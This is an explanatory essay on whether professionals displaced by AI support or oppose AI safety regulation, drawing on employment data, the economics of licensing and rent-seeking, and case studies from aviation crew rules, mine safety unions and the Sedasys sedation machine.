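# Displaced experts as a constituency for or against AI safety regulation

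## Who are the displaced experts, and which AI rules are in dispute?

Displaced experts are trained professionals whose work artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over or credibly threatens to take over. The group includes lawyers, clinicians, performers, writers, artists and programmers, whether or not they have lost their jobs. Since 2023 many of them have tried to influence how governments regulate AI. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike, authors and visual artists sued AI companies, and nurses' associations backed bills in state legislatures.

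These professionals often know better than any legislator where an AI system fails at their work, and they lose income when it does that work well. Advocates of AI safety may therefore find them well-informed allies. Economists have long taken a less flattering view of trades that ask the state to restrain a competitor, which is that they are protecting their own income. Which view fits depends on the rule, and "AI regulation" covers rules that have little in common.

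### Measured and expected job loss

Measured loss is a shortfall in jobs or hiring that appears in payroll and employment records. Expected loss is the shortfall that workers, employers and forecasters think is coming. So far, measured loss is modest and falls mostly on people early in their careers.

The most detailed figures come from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its records up to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and found no economy-wide displacement. They also ranked occupations by "exposure", roughly how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations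 is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

This gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The number of workers who left or lost their jobs changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid.

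Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But they concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that part of the divergence began before generative AI came into wide use, and that the ADP sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do. They call their results descriptive. AI plausibly contributed to the gap, but nobody has yet established by how much.

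*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarised a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group that the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report extended the 2005–19 growth trend in white-collar employment and found a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, with about 33.4 million on the trend line and 31.9 million in fact. It too concluded that the missing workers were never hired. But the gap reflects everything that has changed since 2019, and the report names higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes. The Stanford study is better evidence about AI because it compares workers of the same age.

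French data show a similar pattern in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

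The main contrary evidence comes from Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. The agency's later work also found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada figure that almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in their employment. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had growing difficulty finding work, while job separations have stayed about level with those in other occupations. These findings are compatible, because employment can rise while job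 seekers take longer to find work. The Bank also measures from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot explain all of its result.

Many people expect much larger effects than these. According to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, 62% of French people think AI puts jobs at risk, although empirical studies cannot yet determine its total effect. In the United States, a third of workers feared in February 2025 that AI would mean fewer job opportunities, according to Gallup figures cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. Employers are more pessimistic about the future than about the present. Genre and Parpais, reporting on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, found that firms expected a moderately negative effect on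 employment over the next three years. AI companies publish more alarming possibilities. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, described three levels of disruption that the AI developer Anthropic had set out for the US job market. The headline figure was a loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years.

The workers most exposed to AI often get little news coverage. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports on a ranking by economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France, in which accounting, administrative and secretarial staff came top and women held nearly 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Few of these workers hold a licence that keeps others out of their work, and few own copyrights. Young people whom no firm has hired also have no union to represent them. Bar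 associations, medical societies and performers' unions represent people already established in their occupations, most of whom expect losses they have not yet suffered. These members have good reason to act early, because a profession that waits for losses to appear in payroll data may have little bargaining power left. But their interests can differ from those of the newcomers who have so far borne most of the measured loss.

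### Three kinds of rule

A *frontier safety law* requires developers of the most powerful AI models to assess, disclose or reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

A *practice restriction* reserves a task for licensed people or requires one of them to approve what an AI system produces. It builds on occupational licensing, the legal ban on doing certain work without a state-recognised credential. New York's bill S7263, for instance, would make chatbot owners liable when their chatbots give advice that only a licensed professional may give. Some measures resemble practice restrictions but do much less. Oregon legislators, with the support of the Oregon Nurses Association, passed a bill in 2025 that forbids AI from using the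 title "nurse" or its abbreviations. The bill restricts only the title, so a hospital may still give software tasks that nurses used to do.

A *creator-rights rule* governs consent, payment or disclosure when AI uses a person's work, voice or likeness. Examples include laws on digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance.

Each of these rules can work perfectly without reducing the dangers the others address. Suppose a developer publishes an excellent plan for preventing catastrophe, tests its model for dangerous biological knowledge and reports every serious incident. A tenant who asks that model how long she has to answer an eviction notice may still get the answer thirty days when she has five. If a state bans AI legal advice altogether and enforces the ban, the tenant no longer gets an answer from a chatbot, right or wrong, but the model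 is just as capable of helping with a cyberattack. A developer could also pay every author whose books it used and end up with a model exactly as dangerous as one trained on pirated copies. The payments might slow the developer down by raising its costs, but that would be a side effect, and a rich company can afford them.

The interests of displaced experts and the goals of AI safety sometimes overlap. A duty to disclose a model's training data, for example, could help both a novelist looking for her books and a safety researcher looking for hazardous material. But the overlap has to be shown case by case, because the fact that a rule restrains an AI company isn't evidence that it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

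Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) use "safety" more broadly. In *Position*, they argue that AI safety researchers have concentrated on misuse and existential risk while neglecting what may be the greatest immediate danger, the disruption of people's working lives. They propose two measures that they count as AI safety, support for displaced workers and a collective licensing system that pays creators for training data. One of their reasons links displacement to catastrophe. People influence how a society runs partly because it needs their labour, so replacing that labour could weaken human control over the systems that depend on it. This is a serious argument for caring about displacement, but it gives less support to any particular rule, because a law that preserves lawyers' fees does little for everyone else's bargaining power. Counting income protection as "safety" also makes it harder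 to ask whether it has made anybody safer.

Unions have also proposed rules outside all three categories. A 2025 California bill would have barred employers from relying primarily on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required a human to review such decisions. It covered how employers treat staff, regardless of profession or how powerful the model was. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

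### Licensing, lawsuits, strikes and lobbying

What a profession can obtain depends heavily on what it already has.

Licensing helps experts whose work a statute already defines and reserves for licence holders. Lawyers can invoke laws against unauthorised practice, which make it an offence to provide legal services without a licence, and clinicians have similar statutes. To use these laws against AI, a profession also needs an enforcer, usually a licensing board or a prosecutor, and a legal argument that the statute covers software, since legislators wrote most of these statutes with human impostors in mind. Programmers, novelists and illustrators have no such statute and would first have to persuade a legislature to create one, though few people think novelists should need a licence.

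To sue, a displaced expert must own a right that somebody has infringed. Writers and artists often own the copyright in their work, but salaried programmers usually do not, because their employer owns the code. An individual claim may be worth less than it costs to bring, so whether a lawsuit is practical may depend on whether a court allows many claimants to sue together as a class. Courts also decide only the dispute in front of them, so an author can win compensation for past copying and still face competition from the model.

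To strike, workers need an employer whose business stops without them, a union that can hold its members together, and enough savings to outlast the other side. Hollywood's writers and actors had all three in 2023, but freelance illustrators and translators do not. American labour law gives the right to bargain collectively to employees, not to independent contractors, who risk an antitrust suit if they jointly refuse work. Strikes also lose force as AI improves, because withholding labour hurts an employer only while nothing else can do the work. A licence, by contrast, gives its holders the right to exclude competitors, which becomes more valuable as AI improves.

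American unions began lobbying on AI in earnest in the summer of 2025, after the US Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a bill. The ban would have been an example of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions, then set up a task force to draft model bills for the states, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters, whose members include drivers, backed a bill requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, which would effectively rule out driverless taxis. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, responded that such limits would slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should instead press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers.

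### Why practitioners organise and customers do not

Atkinson's complaint belongs to a long tradition in economics that starts from the puzzle of why some groups lobby at all. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson observed that when a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, even those who did nothing to win it. A self-interested member will therefore leave the work to others. This matters less in a small group, where one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. In a large group no member gains that much, so the common interest goes unserved unless a "selective incentive" rewards those who contribute or penalises those who do not.

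Suppose a state requires a licensed practitioner to approve every document that an AI system drafts. The rule costs 100 million customers $10 each and gives 1 million practitioners $1,000 each, so customers lose $1 billion in total and practitioners gain the same amount. A campaign to keep or repeal the rule costs $20 million.

No customer will spend an evening reading the bill to save $10, and most will never learn that it exists. A practitioner with $1,000 at stake will at least hear of it and may write to a legislator. But practitioners are also a large group, at a million people, and none of them would pay for a $20 million campaign alone. Their advantage is that they already have an association, which can raise the $20 million by adding $20 to each member's annual dues, or 2% of what the members stand to gain. The customers could match that sum with 20 cents each, also 2% of their stake,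 but nobody is in a position to bill them, and collecting the money would cost more than it raised.

Olson's argument covered professions as well as unions and farmers. He pointed out that doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice claims, and that many American states required lawyers to belong to the state bar. These organisations gained political influence as a by-product, because people joined them for other reasons. This helps to explain why lawyers and doctors can mount a campaign quickly, and why programmers, who don't need to join an association to work, find it harder. The same logic applies to the AI companies on the other side of the dispute. They are a far smaller group than any profession, with only a handful of members, and each has billions at stake and can afford a lobbying campaign on its own.

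George Stigler extended the argument from legislatures to regulators. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he proposed that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit and provides politicians with the votes and money they need in return. Besides subsidies and fixed prices, the industry seeks control over who may enter the trade and suppression of substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. Occupational licensing was one of his test cases. When a rule or regulator serves the group it governs or protects instead of the public, this is usually called regulatory capture. A practice restriction on AI could give a profession control over both entry and a substitute, and the officials who enforce it may be members of that profession.

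The $1 billion in the invented example only changes hands, but Gordon Tullock explained in 1967 that people also use up resources trying to win or resist such transfers, and these efforts produce nothing. A burglar, for example, spends time and tools on a theft, and householders spend money on locks. Anne Krueger named the practice rent-seeking in "The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society" (1974), a study of import licences. Rent-seeking means using political or legal means to gain income without producing anything of matching value. Where officials allotted licences according to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build capacity they did not need. Krueger estimated that the rents she could count in India in 1964, the largest part of them from import licences, were worth about 7% of national income. She put the rents from import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 at about 15% of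 national product. Either side can be accused of rent-seeking. Hazra and colleagues accuse the leading AI companies, which in their view lobby for favourable policies and monopolise training data.

Whether the invented rule is bad depends on what customers get for their $10, which the example has so far left out. Suppose that each customer has one document drafted, that one unreviewed document in 2,000 contains an error that costs the customer $50,000, and that a practitioner would catch every such error. The review is then worth $25 to the average customer, who comes out $15 ahead, and customers as a whole gain $1.5 billion. If the error instead occurs once in 10,000 documents, the review is worth $5 and the average customer loses $5. The rule is then protectionism in the strict sense, meaning that it shields a group from competition at a cost to others that its public benefit does not justify.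 The practitioners receive $1,000 and lobby equally hard in both cases. Their lobbying is therefore evidence that they profit from the rule, but whether the rule is justified depends on the error rate.

A rule that protects a scattered public may need a supporter with something to gain, since the public will not organise for or against it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation inside the US government, described such alliances in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". Laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath, and bootleggers, who faced no competition from the shops that day. The Baptists gave politicians reasons they could repeat in public, and the two groups did not have to meet or agree about anything else.

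In disputes over AI, one organisation can argue for both public safety and its members' jobs. The Massachusetts Teamsters argued that autonomous vehicles threaten both, and Paul Feeney, the state senator who introduced their bill, said he wanted rules that "keep people safe and employed". The union's stake in driving jobs is a reason to check the safety claim against crash records, but not to assume it is false.

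## How can a real safety rule be told from a protectionist one?

A rule can be good or bad whatever its supporters' motives are. A rule that puts a paid operator in every driverless taxi prevents the same number of crashes whether the union backing it cares about pedestrians or about jobs. A surgeon who honestly believes that no machine can do her work may still be wrong.

Motive matters in a smaller way, because it affects which evidence reaches legislators. A profession with income at stake will collect cases in which software failed its users, while a developer will collect cases in which it helped them. Neither has much reason to count both. A claim from either of them is a reason to look for evidence that neither side produced, and five questions help to organise the search:

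1. Is there evidence of harm without the rule?
2. Does the rule require a level of performance or a human credential?
3. Would the rule lapse if a machine met the standard?
4. Who writes and enforces the rule?
5. Who bears the cost, including people left with no service?

The answers about harm and cost determine whether a rule is worth having today. What the rule requires and whether it can lapse determine whether it will still be worth having once the software improves. Who writes and enforces it affects how much to trust people's answers to the other questions.

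### Objections to the five questions

To show that a chatbot harms users, regulators have to compare it with what those users would otherwise rely on. A list of its errors is not enough, because banning it helps users only if they would do better without it. Some would hire a competent professional, and others would hire a careless one or nobody. Regulators can collect evidence without waiting for victims, which matters because some harms cannot be undone. They can require testing before release, such as simulations and trials on past cases, as well as reports of near misses. Where they have to act on a guess, they can give the rule an expiry date and collect the missing data in the meantime. Acting on thin evidence is also easier to defend when the harm could kill thousands of people than when it is a badly drafted lease, which money can usually put right.

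A rule that sets a maximum error rate admits anyone who can meet it, while a rule that requires a licensed radiologist's signature excludes everyone else, however accurate they are. Defenders of credentials reply that much professional work is hard to measure. There is no agreed error rate for advice on whether to settle a divorce, they argue, and a licence at least identifies someone who has passed an exam and whom a board can strike off. That is a fair reason to rely on credentials for such work, but the profession should still have to show that licence holders do better on average, which researchers can study even when regulators cannot grade each piece of advice. A law can also make someone answerable without requiring a licence, by holding the AI developer liable and obliging it to carry insurance.

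If a safety rule lapses once a machine passes a test, developers may train the machine for that test, and it may then fail on cases the test left out or change with the next update. This is a strong objection to any rule that ends automatically and for good, but a much weaker one to permission that a regulator grants for defined tasks, monitors and can withdraw. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew such a permission, a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) put the number of affected aircraft at roughly 1,250. The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) linked the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the operating conditions. The exemption concerned human pilots, but a regulator could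 treat software the same way if it checks whether users keep to the conditions.

Practitioners have a good argument for writing the rules themselves, since outsiders may not recognise bad work. The other people with technical knowledge often work for the companies that want to sell the machine. In aviation, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that manufacturers could capture the regulator, and it blames commercial pressure for wrong decisions in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Expertise is a reason to hear practitioners and let them help design tests, but it is not a reason to give either them or manufacturers the deciding vote on who may compete with them.

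One objection to counting the people left without a service is that it can excuse selling the poor a worse product. If a legislature allows cheap AI advice because poor people cannot afford lawyers, it may stop looking for ways to get them lawyers. That danger is real, but people who need help this year can only use what is available this year, so for them AI advice should be compared with what they would otherwise have, which is often nothing. Confident wrong advice can still be worse than nothing, because it may keep someone from ringing a court clerk.

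### What licensing does to price, quality and access

Economists have decades of data on occupational licensing, which restricts human competitors in much the same way that practice restrictions restrict AI. Nobody has that much data on the AI restrictions themselves.

Kleiner and Krueger (2013) surveyed American workers in "Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market" and found that 29% needed a government licence for their job. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than otherwise similar unlicensed workers, though some of that gap may reflect abilities that a survey cannot measure. Blair and Chung (2019) used a stronger design in "How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?", comparing places on either side of the border between a state that licensed an occupation and one that did not. They estimated that licensing reduced the number of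 people working in the occupation by 17–27%.

Higher prices could be worth paying for better work, so the most useful studies also measure quality. "Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?" (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) used the dental records of 464 Air Force recruits who had grown up under licensing rules of varying strictness. Recruits from strict states had no healthier teeth, though the strictest rules raised the price of dental work by about 11%. "Consumer Protection in an Online World" (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied transactions on a website where people hire tradesmen for home improvements. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. Satisfaction is a weak measure of safety, however, because customers may not discover an electrician's bad wiring for years.

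The closest human parallel to requiring a professional to approve an AI system's work is requiring a doctor's involvement when nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, prescribe controlled drugs. Some American states require this, and others let nurse practitioners prescribe independently. "Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements" (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared states as these laws changed. Stricter laws raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3–16% and moved working hours and pay from nurse practitioners to doctors. The study found no sign that strictness affected infant mortality or malpractice premiums, but these are blunt measures of the quality of a check-up, so it could have missed a small benefit.

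Licensing has also saved lives. "Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health" (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives of the time had no formal training, and infection after childbirth was often fatal, so even a modest requirement could prevent some very dangerous practices.

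A restriction can also harm people who can no longer afford the service. Carroll and Gaston (1981), in "Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received", found that states with stricter licensing of electricians had fewer electricians per head and more accidental electrocutions, presumably because more people did their own wiring. This correlation is old, and the states differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it points to a harm that studies of licensed electricians' work would miss.

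In "A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States", Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimated that licensing, on balance, destroyed about 12% of the total value that workers and consumers got from an occupation. Consumers valued the licensed service more, which offset about 80% of the price increase, and workers bore most of the loss. But the estimate is based on occupations that some states license and others do not, so it is weak evidence about surgeons, whom every state licenses.

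The studies fairly consistently find higher prices and fewer practitioners under licensing, but only some find better quality. The clearest benefit was in a trade where unqualified work often killed people. A profession that wants to restrict AI from practicing in its field therefore needs its own evidence that the restriction would improve quality. None of the studies tested software, whose errors may differ from those of an unlicensed human, for instance by reaching millions of users at once.

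### When practitioners run the regulator

American antitrust law partly addresses the problem of professions that police their own competitors. It normally forbids competitors from acting together to drive out a rival, but since *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the Supreme Court has exempted restraints that a state imposes as a sovereign. Licensing boards are state agencies and long assumed that the exemption covered them.

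North Carolina's dental board had eight members: six practising dentists elected by other dentists, one hygienist and one consumer representative. In the 1990s dentists began to offer teeth whitening, which could be lucrative, and by about 2003 kiosks and salons were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and only rarely about harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters on official paper ordering non-dentists and their suppliers to stop. It also wrote to discourage shopping centres from renting space to whitening kiosks. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, and the board had not asked a court whether the law covered it. The letters drove the non-dentists out of the market.

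The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, brought a case against the board. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the FTC. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates has antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises it, and that the mere ability to intervene does not count as active supervision. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not participate in the same market.

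Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency and that this should have settled the case. He also objected that the majority had not made clear what counted as a controlling number or an active market participant, and warned that states might have to replace practitioners with officials who knew less about the work. The majority answered that a state can keep its practitioners as long as someone disinterested reviews their decisions.

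The ruling applies to how a board behaves, so a board of practising lawyers or doctors that sent similar letters to an AI company would face the same antitrust risk. But a legislature can still pass a plainly protectionist statute and remain immune. The Court also did not decide whether teeth whitening at a kiosk was safe.

### The third person in the cockpit

American airlines spent decades arguing about whether a jet needed two people in the cockpit or three. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the dispute to the 1930s. A 1948 federal rule required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. Weight was a crude measure of how hard an aircraft was to fly, and military and foreign operators flew the first big jets without the extra crew member that American airlines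 had to carry. In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight limit for new designs and instead required manufacturers to show that the proposed crew could handle the workload.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, kept pressing for a third crew member and won some of these disputes through bargaining and arbitration. United Airlines flew the Boeing 737 with a crew of three long after the FAA had certified it for two. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, ALPA explains that it wanted another set of eyes and hands in case a pilot fell ill or the workload became too high.

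In August 1980 the FAA certified the new DC-9-80 airliner for a crew of two, and ALPA objected strongly. President Reagan set up the task force the following March, after an agreement with the union that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA flight operations chief and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings, observed flights from airliner cockpits, and drew their analysts mainly from NASA and the Air Force, which had no stake in the dispute.

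Boeing submitted accident statistics in support of two-person crews, and the union submitted statistics in support of three. The task force found no serious fault in Boeing's data, but was not convinced that they showed either crew size to be safer. It rejected the union's comparison, which grouped two-person jets with turboprops, a type with a higher rate of crew-related accidents. It then built its own data set of 230 accidents on American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had listed a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them. Such accidents were slightly rarer with two-person crews than with three-person crews per million departures (1.46 against 1.73), but more common per million flight hours (1.58 against 0.96). Neither difference was statistically significant. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports.

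Some evidence did support the union. In a voluntary reporting system, two-person crews appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude more often. The third crew member had also been the first to see the other aircraft in 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to evade. But three-person aircraft had more reported near-collisions per departure, and nobody had verified the voluntary reports. McLucas and colleagues concluded that, after more than 19 million departures with two-person crews, the safety records of two-person and three-person crews were statistically indistinguishable. They also concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member on the DC-9-80 or on the larger Boeing and Airbus jets then in development.

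The proposed rule did badly on most of the five questions. Nobody could show that its absence caused harm, it required a person, and it would have added a salary to the cost of every flight with no measurable gain in safety. But ALPA did accept in principle that the rule might lapse if improved conditions made a third crew member unnecessary.

The task force nevertheless thought it a mistake to attribute the union's position solely to job security, or the airlines' position solely to profit. It noticed that pilots used to crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to crews of two did not. Although the pilots were wrong about the third seat, much of what they knew about flying was still useful, and the task force adopted several of the union's concerns. It recommended that the FAA involve ordinary airline pilots in certifying new aircraft, study their workload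 more closely and consider ALPA's proposal for an early collision-avoidance system.

### Airliners with one pilot awake

When manufacturers later proposed reducing crews again, pilots' unions objected again, and this time the evidence supported them. On long-haul flights, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that a flight could carry fewer pilots in total. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on simulator experiments, a large survey, industry interviews and earlier research, and concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

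They explain their reasons by describing in detail what a machine would have to do to replace the second pilot. It would have to notice when the other pilot became incapacitated, which took pilots an average of 90 seconds in one simulation study. A human can spot sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd input, and can ask a question to make sure. The sensors that the researchers reviewed were less reliable, especially when the incapacity was partial. The machine would also have to check the other pilot's work. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back. A sleeping pilot can't be relied on to take over immediately, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers also considered toilet breaks, which healthy pilots take slightly more often than every 150 minutes,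 the length of the solo period in the experiments.

These findings are limited because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the planned systems, and one of the simulator experiments had few participants. The study therefore showed that nobody had proved the idea safe, which is weaker than proving it dangerous. The 1981 task force could draw on millions of flights with two-person crews. No such record exists for large airliners with one pilot awake, and none can exist until a regulator allows such flights.

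A strict demand for proof could thus protect pilots' jobs for ever. To get round this, EASA wants the benefit of new cockpit technology, including systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, to be shown first on flights that still carry two pilots. Data would then accumulate while a human remained as a backup. The agency has not promised to approve smaller crews afterwards, but it has named the kind of evidence that could persuade it. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) also reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further. Pilots' representatives welcomed the result. According to FLYER, a British aviation magazine, the European Cockpit Association considered single-pilot airliners stalled, at least for now.

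Pilots asked for the larger crew in both 1981 and 2025, and they had much the same financial interest each time. Judging their demands by motive would have meant accepting both or rejecting both. The investigators instead asked whether the smaller crew was as safe, so they could reach opposite answers.

### Mines and workplace inspections

Passengers have at least one reason to trust pilots who argue for safety, since the pilots are on the same aircraft. Coal miners have even more at stake because they are the people most likely to die if the mine is unsafe. The United Mine Workers of America helped win the federal mine safety law of 1969. In unionised mines, its safety committees do their own inspections, accompany government inspectors and can shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases.

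Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, tested whether this makes a difference by comparing union and non-union underground mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. She used quarterly records from 2,635 mines, 355 of which had a union at some point, and adjusted for factors including size, age, productivity, location and past penalties. Union mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29–83% fewer deaths. But they reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds, including strains that build up over time.

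The most likely explanation for this odd combination is a difference in reporting. A company can discourage a miner from reporting a sore back, but it can hardly hide a death, and union mines compare better with nonunion mines on injuries that are harder to conceal. This may also be why earlier studies, which covered the 1970s and 1980s and often counted all injuries together, found either no benefit from unions or a worse record in union mines.

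Morantz could not assign unions to mines at random, so other differences may account for part of the gap. She had no data on miners' ages, for example. Most scholars believe dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make her estimates too low. The result for deaths was erratic, and between 2005 and 2010 it was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on traumatic injuries is firmer, particularly for larger mines and for the years after 1998.

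Unions also affect how well the state enforces its rules. *Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991) found that unionised workplaces were more likely to enforce federal health and safety standards and to be inspected by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency responsible for most American workplaces. Equitable Growth's *Unions and the enforcement of labor rights* cites it among several papers with similar conclusions. But workers in hazardous plants may be more inclined both to join a union and to call an inspector, in which case the union would not be the cause.

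Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement*, largely removed that problem by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with ones where it narrowly lost. These workplaces should be much alike, so any later difference probably comes from the union. After narrow wins, OSHA inspected more often, cited more violations and imposed larger penalties. The share of inspections that worker representatives attended also rose by about 27 percentage points. Sojourner and Yang did not measure injuries in this comparison, so it does not show that more inspections reduce them, but the mining results make that more plausible.

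A written safety rule may thus achieve more when an organised group has a reason to see it enforced. This is an argument for involving displaced experts in AI regulation, since a hospital's nurses will notice a failing AI system before any inspector does. The argument is limited, however, because miners were protecting themselves from injury, whereas a lawyer who objects to a chatbot risks losing income and the client bears the risk of bad advice. A practice restriction also decides who may do the work, which the mine safety rules did not.

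### The sedation machine

Anaesthesiologists were in the lawyer's position when Johnson & Johnson developed Sedasys, a machine that gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. Propofol works and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, so its American label reserved it for people trained in general anaesthesia. A nurse or a doctor without that training could operate Sedasys, which tracked oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

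The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the device. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, the society said that safety data were lacking, that the machine had limited means of measuring oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and that it could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. These were specific claims about performance, and a trial could address at least some of them.

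In May 2009 an expert panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 8–2 to recommend approving Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys sedation machine with conditions, The Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* reported. The FDA rejected the machine anyway, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. It then asked for data from a trial with anaesthesiologists in the control group. The company protested that the FDA had never raised this before, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*.

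In "Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation for Upper Endoscopy and Colonoscopy", Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 1,000 adults either to the Sedasys machine or to the older drugs that endoscopy teams gave without an anaesthesiologist. Patients on Sedasys had less trouble with low blood oxygen. The trial therefore showed that Sedasys compared well with one common form of care, but not that it matched an anaesthesiologist. The comparison with the older drugs was the relevant one for patients whose clinics would never have called in an anaesthesiologist.

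FDA (2013) finally approved Sedasys for light to moderate sedation of healthy or mildly ill adults in two kinds of examination, provided an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. The society responded by forming a committee to review the restrictions, and its leaders planned to meet the company about supervision, training and further studies, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. Johnson & Johnson promised less oversedation and faster recovery in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS System* (2013). But few hospitals bought the machine, and the company withdrew it in March 2016.

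The evidence is mixed on whether the profession drove a useful rival off the market. The US National Science Foundation's *Case study* classified the cause as a lack of market demand and listed the anaesthesiologists' opposition as one part of it. It also pointed to the small number of permitted procedures and to a safety feature, added to win approval, that let the machine lower the dose by itself but allowed only a clinician to raise it. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentioned disappointing sales and a wider restructuring of the company's device business, as well as pushback from anaesthesiologists.

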